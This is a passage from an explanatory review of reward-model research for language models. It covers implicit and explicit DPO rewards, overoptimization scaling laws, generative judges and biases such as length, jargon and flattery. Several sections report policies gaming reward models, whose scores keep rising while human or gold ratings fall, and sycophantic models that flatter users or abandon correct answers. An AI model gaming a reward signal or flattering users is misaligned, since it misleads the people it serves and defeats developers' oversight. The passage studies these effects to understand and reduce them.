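| Chatbot Arena | New pairs from the same dataset | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's dialogues | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers to Reddit questions | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Summaries | 55.2% | 58.7% |

The implicit rewards average 57% accuracy on unfamiliar human choices, and the explicit ones average 59%. This gap is small compared with how far both fall when the people, prompts and instructions change. Some of the drop occurs because people were asked different questions. In part of Anthropic's data, for example, labellers had to pick the more harmful response, and the other one counted as preferred, while visitors to Chatbot Arena voted for the better response. Larger models transferred better, but their accuracy also fell.

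Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had compared. In another, they kept the prompts but used responses from a different language model, and GPT-4 chose between them. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit DPO reward in both tests.

The difference between explicit and implicit rewards can affect training. Lin and colleagues had a small chatbot write several responses to each prompt, used either an explicit or an implicit reward to select the best and worst, and trained the chatbot on the resulting pairs. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval started at 10.1%. After two rounds, it rose to 13.9% with explicit rewards and 11.1% with implicit ones. A language model judged the responses, so these results don't show which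 chatbot people would have preferred.

### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. Both kinds of reward model can be trained from the same language model with the same data and loss, differing only in how they compute the reward. An explicit model computes it from the hidden state at the end of the response, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of every token.

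Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even if its model hasn't learned to write correct ones. This counts against one suggested explanation, that an implicit reward has a harder task because its model must learn to produce good answers in order to recognize them. To separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1, the probability of a correct answer needs to grow by a factor of at most about 22,000. If that probability started at one in a trillion, the model would still almost never write a correct answer.

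One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route higher with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for an explicit reward model. Yet the model behind the implicit reward failed to generate a single correct route, even for the networks it had seen in training.

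The explanation that Razin and colleagues favour concerns how each kind of reward generalizes to new wording. If a training step leaves the hidden states unchanged, the score that an explicit model gives to a new response changes in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is the hidden state after one of the responses. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so an explicit model trained on "Yes" over "No" should also score "Sure" above "Nope".

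This doesn't help an implicit reward. Suppose a language model answers a prompt with "Yes" 30% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 20%. Training it to favour "Yes" over "No" raises "Yes" to 59% and cuts "No" to 5%. If the hidden states are fixed, "Sure" and "Nope" fall in proportion, to 22% and 14%. Each loses 28% of its probability, so their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, accuracy on unseen one-word responses stays at 50% however long training continues.

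With longer responses, implicit rewards can reverse a preference when the responses are reworded, which is worse than failing to learn it. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so raising the probability of the chosen wording can lower that of its synonyms, and lowering the probability of the rejected wording can raise that of its synonyms. The researchers trained four models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with four agreeing responses marked as chosen and four disagreeing responses marked as rejected. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

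For a more realistic test, the researchers trained both kinds of reward from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. In one set of runs, they trained on UltraFeedback, the chat dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. In another, they trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The table gives the average accuracies.

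| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

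The clearest result is in the fifth row, where the implicit rewards had learned to judge one set of maths solutions almost perfectly but were close to guessing on another. Explicit models don't always generalize better, though. In the third row, implicit rewards trained on chat were ten points more accurate than explicit ones on maths and code. Razin and colleagues say other factors must be involved and leave them to future work.

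They also tested whether two other differences could explain the gap. Implicit rewards use the hidden states at every token, and they subtract the reference model's log probability. The gap remained when they gave explicit models every token's hidden state. It also remained when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward.

The first row is harder to reconcile with the earlier measurements. Lin and colleagues found gaps of less than three points on new UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten. The two teams used different language models, and Lin and colleagues had tuned their training settings on this dataset. Neither paper shows how much of the gap better settings could remove.

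The paraphrase and translation tests assume that rewriting never changes which response is better, because the researchers kept the original labels after GPT-4.1 had rewritten the responses. This is safe when one response agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, but less safe for two chat answers that differ mainly in tone, since a paraphrase could remove the reason for the original choice. The tests show how the two kinds of reward generalize, but they contain no human choices because the original labels came from GPT-4.

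### Which response the trained model is more likely to write

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether chatbots trained on preferences learn to favour the responses that labellers chose. They measured how often such a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. This differs from the accuracy of an implicit reward, which depends on how much each probability has changed since training began.

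Most of the models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset that records how raters' votes were split, Llama 2 7B Chat ranked the chosen response higher in only 40% of pairs. Chosen responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, which partly explains why the accuracy was below 50%. Correcting for length raised it to 53%.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. For the Llama model, the median across a range of values of β was 99% without the length correction and 97% with it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to existing models, because it assumes training on the votes for the test pairs themselves, and developers often don't disclose what data they used. But the researchers also studied DPO directly and found that when the reference model was more likely to write the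 rejected response than the preferred one, training rarely reversed that order, even for pairs in the training data.

The researchers consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward, since users see responses that come from the model's probabilities. A chatbot with low ranking accuracy could still write good answers nearly all the time, because a good answer can be worded in countless ways and the chatbot may give a low probability to the exact text that a labeller chose. The result also means that "the model prefers this response" can refer to two different quantities, the response's probability and its implicit reward.

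### Choices that labellers might take back

Both kinds of reward can predict human choices well above chance when the people, prompts and responses resemble those in the training data. Some evidence suggests that the percentages predicted by explicit models are also accurate. On unfamiliar data, the predictions can be little better than guesses.

These tests only compare responses to the same prompt, so none of them shows that a score measures a level of approval. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge a similar limit when they test their preference models for gender bias, saying that the scores "are not directly meaningful" and analysing the differences between them instead. The benchmarks also can't reliably predict how people will rate a chatbot trained to raise its score, because training can produce responses unlike any in the test.

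A reward model can do better on a test against fresh labels from the same people by predicting their mistakes, such as choosing the parking answer with the wrong deadline. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

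The researchers tested the preference models against an independent standard, a small set of comparisons they had written themselves to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model chose the better response 86% of the time, while another team had reported an average of 75% for people. But the model was confidently wrong on three pairs. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a polished answer with misleading information.

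The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. One response apologized for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College at length, but said that a candidate needs at least 250 of 270 electoral votes. A candidate actually needs 270 of 538. The preference models scored the second response much higher. The researchers suggest that this happened because a person had written it and the training data contained only responses from language models. But crowdworkers who overlooked broken links might well have chosen it too, and a test based on their choices would then have counted the models' error as a success.

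## What happens to human ratings when a model is trained to raise the score

A test on fresh preference pairs shows how well a reward model scores ordinary responses. But reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection select for responses with unusually high scores. Some of these responses are good, but others score high because of errors in the reward model.

Suppose one parking answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds an undeserved 5 points to its score, and all the other answers score the same. Only about 0.2% of test pairs contain the phrase, so it hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy. It rarely affects best-of-16 selection either, because the chance that any of the 16 answers contains it is only 1.6%. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 samples. Under reinforcement learning, the optimal policy uses the phrase in 13% of its answers if β is 1, and in 96% if β is 0.5.

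Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate such failures to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The mildest form involves random error. If the true quality of responses and the error in their scores both follow bell curves, then on average

quality above average = (score above average) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

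where V_quality and V_error are the variances of the quality and the error. If the two are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. Random error of this kind makes training less effective than the scores suggest. It can't make the responses worse, because a higher score still means higher quality on average.

Quality can fall as the score rises only if the relationship between the two changes as responses become less like the training data. For example, labellers might prefer answers about parking rules that give a specific number of days, and in the training data such answers might usually be correct. A policy trained on the resulting scores can learn to give a specific number whether or not it is correct.

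### How labellers judged heavily optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured such a decline in 2020 using human labellers. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. The labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

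Light training on the score improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. One overoptimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the reference model, compared with about 1.8 for best-of-16 selection.

People liked the summaries from the researchers' main policies, which were trained more moderately. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the original writers' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate example summaries. Labellers also rated how much they liked each summary from 1 to 7, instead of choosing between two. They gave the top overall rating to 45% of the summaries from a policy with 6.7 billion parameters and to 23% of the original writers'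 summaries. Raising the score therefore also raised approval up to a point, at least among labellers whom the researchers had trained to share their standards.

The reward models were also less accurate on summaries written by the trained policies. They matched labellers' choices on 62% of pairs of these summaries, compared with 66% to 71% of pairs written by a model that had only imitated examples. Some of this drop may be because the trained policies' summaries were more alike and so harder to rank.

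The decline also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. The researchers used best-of-N selection, with up to 2,048 samples, to maximize ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

The declining curve comes from one task and an early version of the reward model, so it doesn't show how much another chatbot could be trained before people liked it less.

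### A large reward model in place of people

Drawing such a curve precisely takes many labels, because researchers have to measure small differences between many policies. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a small model's scores and measured how the gold scores changed.

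The gold score at first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. (Gao and colleagues use d for its square root.) The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold gain = α√d − βd

reinforcement learning: gold gain = √d · (α − β log √d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the reward model and the optimization method, and this β is not the strength of the penalty. In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly the errors offset it.

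For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N. The gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when √d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Under the formula, the gain falls back to zero when d reaches 25, but that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-N selection therefore rarely goes far enough to lose all of its gain, whereas reinforcement learning can easily reach a divergence of 25.

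The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could gain more before quality fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

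A KL penalty during reinforcement learning only made the policy stop diverging from the initial model sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. It didn't improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the eventual fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, because random error alone would only have slowed the gains. They did not expect that their policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they say the curves may not hold for systems that can.

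None of these curves measures human approval. The gold model learned from InstructGPT's labellers, who might prefer the confident 28-day answer. If the gold model also scores that answer higher, a policy that always writes such answers would count as a success in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. The small reward models may also share errors with the gold model, since all of them started from versions of GPT-3. Training that exploited a shared error would raise both scores, so the gold score would fall less than human ratings would.

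### Checking one preference model with another

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a test that doesn't need a larger model. Anthropic's researchers split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a policy to raise the first model's scores and used the second model to score its responses. If only the first model's scores go up, the policy is probably exploiting quirks that model learned from its half of the data.

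The researchers found significant robustness failures as training pushed policies towards much higher scores. They trusted the scores only within the range where they had checked their calibration.

The second preference model in this test stands in for people, but it can't detect errors that it shares with the first. For example, both halves of the data would contain the crowdworkers' choices of responses with broken web links, so both models could learn to reward such links. Both scores would then rise as the policy wrote more of them.

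The researchers also updated the policies roughly once a week for about five weeks and had crowdworkers compare the latest responses, which added 22,000 comparisons. Responses that were unfamiliar to the old preference model then became training data for the next one. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β√d · log k to the final gold score. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from round to round. New comparisons also can't correct a mistake that labellers keep making.

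### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and two related methods, on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It measures how often GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred a model's response to one from the dataset.

As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning described the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in d. Their formula for best-of-N, a quadratic in √d, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which formula is right. Correcting for response length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

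"Overoptimization" can't mean quite the same thing for an implicit DPO reward as it does for a reward model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the implicit reward equals the penalty strength times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it is never negative and rises whenever the divergence does. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 50 has an average implicit reward of 5.0, even if the divergence comes from learning to write nonsense.

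In DPO, overoptimization therefore means fitting the recorded choices so closely, and moving so far from the reference model, that an outside judge rates the responses lower. Likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses, can contribute by shifting probability to responses that no labeller compared. Only a judge other than the policy can show whether those responses are good. Here the judge was GPT-4, so the win rates don't show when people would have started rating the responses lower.

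### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine that the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available and a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, they prove that no method can improve the average reward by more than

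σ · √( 2 · min{ d, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. One is that a policy that stays close to the reference model can't gain much, however good its reward model is. This limit grows with √d, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest. The best of n random draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average, so even a perfect ranking of those responses can't do better than that.

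To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

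The first two formulas fit almost equally well but give very different predictions for larger datasets. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raised the peak gain. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 150 million comparisons under the log M formula and about 1.2 billion under √(log M). When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model. In tests on the larger models with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better.

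The formula describes how high the gain can go, but not why it falls afterwards. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the reward model's score is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Raising such a score can never lower the average true reward, so overoptimization can't happen in that case. In the experiments, the researchers either picked the highest-scoring response or gave more weight to higher-scoring ones. They didn't train a policy or involve people.

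### More accurate judges that train worse models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether developers should simply use the reward model that is most accurate on test pairs, as these results might suggest. It used generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write a verdict instead of giving each response a score. Some wrote only the verdict, and others reasoned in writing first.

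The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of stories from Reddit, with the story that got more votes marked as preferred. On new pairs of human-written stories, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used each smaller judge to train a story-writing policy with online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy.

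On pairs of human-written stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, so the gold judge would prefer the better policy's story about 67% of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the statistical uncertainty was small enough to rule out a tie.

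Accuracy also didn't predict results among copies of a reasoning judge saved during a single training run. An intermediate copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

One possible reason is that accuracy counts a judge's errors regardless of their direction. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes on 20% of pairs, while another is wrong on only 10%, but always because it prefers stories that end with a moral. The second judge is more accurate, but its mistakes teach the policy to end every story with a moral, while the first judge's mistakes tend to cancel out during training. Accuracy on human-written stories also can't show how a judge will handle the stories a policy writes after hundreds of training steps. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause, and their two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they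 reasoned.

Other results from the study complicate the usual advice about overoptimization. Larger verdict-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Weakening the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so moving further from the reference model helped throughout the tested range.

Repetitive writing also received high gold ratings. In one case, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak rating began with the same line. When the researchers had a different language model compare peak stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to half to show which kind led to better stories. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may have been biased towards policies trained by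 similar judges. People's votes influenced the gold judge's training, but nobody rated the policies' stories.

### Forecasting the gain in human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to use human ratings to predict the effect of optimization before it happens. Suppose a developer has 300 responses, each rated by at least two people, and wants to know whether selecting for a reward model's score would improve a much larger set. Choi and colleagues use the 300 responses to forecast how much that selection would raise the average human rating.

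They represent optimization by changing how often each response appears, using the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. It multiplies each response's original share by exp(t · r) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the response's score and t is 1 divided by the penalty strength. For small values of t, the average human rating changes in proportion to t, while the KL divergence d grows in proportion to t². The gain is therefore roughly proportional to √d. Adding the next term gives

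gain in average human rating ≈ A√d + Bd

The first coefficient is

A = √2 × (correlation between scores and human ratings) × (standard deviation of the human ratings)

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, A is 0.71. At d = 0.10, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 points. If a reward model's scores have no correlation with human ratings, A is zero, however consistent the scores are.

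B describes how the relationship bends. If z is a response's score in standard deviations above or below the average, and J is its human rating minus the average rating, then

B = mean(J · z²) − ⅔ · mean(J · z) · mean(z³)

The first term is negative when responses with extreme scores, high or low, have below-average ratings overall. The second term corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores.

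Two reward models can have the same correlation with human ratings but different values of B. A model that reliably identifies terrible answers but doesn't distinguish good answers from excellent ones will tend to have a negative B, because selecting for its higher scores soon stops raising human ratings. A model that identifies excellent answers but doesn't distinguish poor ones from terrible ones will tend to have a positive B. With A at 0.71, a B of −0.5 lowers the forecast gain at d = 0.10 from 0.22 to 0.17 points.

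The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. But Gao and colleagues fitted theirs to results from strong optimization, while Choi and colleagues derive theirs for very small changes and checked it mainly up to d = 0.10. Choi and colleagues explicitly reject extending the formula to predict a peak, which in the example would be at d = 0.5. They treat a negative B as a sign that the gains are slowing, not as a prediction that ratings will eventually fall.

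A divergence of 0.10 is a small change. If scores follow a bell curve, it raises the average score by about 0.45 standard deviations. Choosing the better of two responses gives a divergence of about 0.19. The overoptimized summaries came from a policy with a divergence of 250.

The researchers tested the forecast on existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Most tests used one person's ratings as the score to optimize and the other people's ratings as the outcome. Another test used scores from GPT-4o. The table shows the results at d = 0.10, in each collection's own rating units.

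| Items | Source of the scores | Actual gain | Average error using A alone | Average error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Forecasts using both coefficients missed the actual gain by 4% to 17% on average. Some simpler ways of fitting a curve to the same ratings did about as well, so the formula's main advantage is that A and B have clear meanings. B is harder to estimate than A. Depending on the collection, 25% to 53% of the estimates of B were too uncertain to rule out zero. Adding extreme scores to 1% of the items in the story collection made those estimates useless.

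These results measure real human ratings, but only of texts that already existed. Giving more weight to higher-scoring texts can't create the strange new responses that a policy may produce during training.

Choi and colleagues therefore also tried the forecast on a model trained with DPO. They used a reward model to choose the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt and trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 968 such pairs. A second reward model, which wasn't used in training, stood in for human raters. The researchers took 32 existing responses to each of 200 other prompts and gave more weight to those that DPO had made more likely, rather than scoring new responses from the trained model.

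DPO raised the second reward model's average score by 0.021 at an average divergence of about 0.04. Reweighting the same responses directly by the first reward model's scores, with the same divergence, would have raised it by 0.042, so DPO achieved about half of this ideal gain. The forecast came within 0.004 of the ideal gain on average but missed the actual gain by 0.017, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.

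DPO probably fell short because some of the changes it made didn't affect the score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move away from its starting point without changing the reward model's score or the quality of its responses. For example, a model that starts writing "14 days" as "fourteen days" diverges further from its starting point, but its answer to the parking question is no better.

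## What else moves the score: length, style, flattery and the base model

To find out which features of a response affect its score, researchers either change one feature and score the response again, or score thousands of responses and compare how the scores vary with their features.

Suppose someone pads the 14-day parking answer with two empty sentences and its score rises by 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 62% of labellers would choose the padded version. If about 62% do, the score predicts their choices correctly, however little the padding helps the user. If only 40% do, the score rose even though most labellers prefer the original. Evidence that a reward model favours long answers therefore doesn't show that its scores mispredict people's choices, because testing that requires people to compare the same answers.

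### Length

Length is an early and well-known example. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied its relationship to RLHF in *A Long Way to Go*. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) note in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that earlier work of this kind found a correlation between response length and labellers' choices in preference datasets. Some researchers blamed reward models for chatbots' long answers after training. Attempts to remove length bias had mixed success, and it often reappeared even when developers balanced the lengths in their data.

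Labellers may choose longer responses for the extra information, so a correlation between length and preference doesn't show that people like length itself. For example, a longer answer about a parking ticket may explain how to appeal as well as give the deadline. A model that can't distinguish information from padding could learn from those choices to reward word count. Separating the effect of length from that of information requires pairs of responses that differ in length and little else.

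### The same altered answers, judged by models and people

Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, cancels out most side effects of rewriting. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people compared the two versions in each pair.

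On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers call this the miscalibration rate, although it counts disagreements about which response is better and doesn't test predicted percentages. Some of the disagreement is noise in the votes. If 70% of people prefer one version, the majority of three will pick the other 22% of the time. People could also answer "tie", and the formula, as printed, counts the majority as against the altered version unless most of the three chose it.

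The results differ greatly between features. Reward models favoured the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so the two disagreed on at most about 15% of pairs. Jargon and vagueness are the clearest cases of reward models favouring something that people don't. For these features, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

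Bharadwaj and colleagues also compare how often a model scores the altered version higher with how often people choose it, and suggest that the two rates should ideally be close. This comparison can make an accurate model look biased. Suppose that in every pair, 54% of people prefer the version with jargon. A perfect reward model would give that version a margin of 0.16 each time and so rank it first in 100% of pairs. Checking whether a model exaggerates people's liking for jargon requires looking at the size of the margin. This objection doesn't explain the models' actual results on jargon and vagueness, though, because there they mostly ranked the less popular version first.

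The reward models may have learned to score jargon highly from labellers' choices in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset on which all four models had trained. When only one response contained jargon, labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People favoured jargon less in the altered pairs, where little else differed. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expert knowledge, which labellers have good reason to prefer. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more easily when it is isolated. Under either explanation, a reward model can fit labellers' choices and still learn to reward something they don't want.

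The researchers then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep scoring that response lower. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models hadn't favoured either feature more often than people did, so the training penalized a preference that people shared. With only 100 pairs per feature, changes of three to five points may be due to chance. A developer might accept a model that predicts people's choices less well if it also rewards flattery less, but the score would partly reflect the developer's view of what people ought to prefer.

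In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) alter prompts and responses in ten ways that imitate ordinary use, and measure how the predicted probability of the preferred response changes. This can reveal damage that a count of correct rankings misses. For example, a typo in the user's question might cut that probability from 73% to 60% without changing which response ranks first. They measure the size of the damage by dividing the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls across pairs. They report that reward models with such weaknesses also do worse when used to train chatbots. The test assumes that people's choices would stay equally firm after the change, which is plausible for a typo but less so for a change of style.

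### Flattery

Researchers use "sycophancy" for responses that flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that labellers in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one, and selecting responses by a preference model's score, or training a model to raise that score, sometimes made responses less truthful.

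On this evidence, labellers share the bias to some extent, so a reward model without it would predict their choices less well. On the altered pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, but often on different pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time, so a reward model whose rankings were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on about 50% of pairs. The actual figure was 40.6%, which is not much better.

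Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A reward model trained on labels from judges like these could learn to favour flattery much more than people do, and still score well on test pairs that the same judges had labelled.

Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 saved versions of open models, taken before, during and after post-training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model did. Some of the post-trained models had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet gone through preference optimization, so a reward model's score may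 not fully explain the behaviour.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found five main definitions. They criticize the field for not studying how people perceive the responses. The votes on altered pairs only partly fill this gap, because someone who picks a flattering answer may not have noticed the flattery, or may have noticed and not minded.

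### Confident mistakes

The labeller who picked the 28-day parking answer was responding to its confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by generating responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive responses, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement when they looked for errors. Overall preference ratings reflected many kinds of error but underrepresented factual mistakes and inconsistency.

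Suppose labellers pick a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time when both are hesitant, but only 45% of the time when the wrong one is assertive. An accurate reward model would then score the assertive wrong answer 0.2 higher than the hesitant correct one, although most labellers would reject it if they checked the facts.

Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes responses more assertive, by more than its other effects would explain. To reduce the problem, they recommend using trained annotators who have an incentive to be careful, or carefully combining the answers of several annotators. Combining answers only helps if the annotators make different mistakes.

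### Scoring every one-word answer

Studies of altered responses test only features that someone has thought of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected preferences by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

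The scores had no common scale. One model's average across the tokens they shared was −30.4, and another's was 16.6. The rankings also differed. One small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first and had "sonder", an invented word for realizing that strangers have lives as complex as one's own, in its top ten. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked tokens were slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

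Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word was, the researchers still found this effect in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever. They suspect it comes from the underlying language models, which learned to give common words a high probability. People also tend to like what is familiar, so without human ratings of the same words it is hard to tell how much of the effect the models added.

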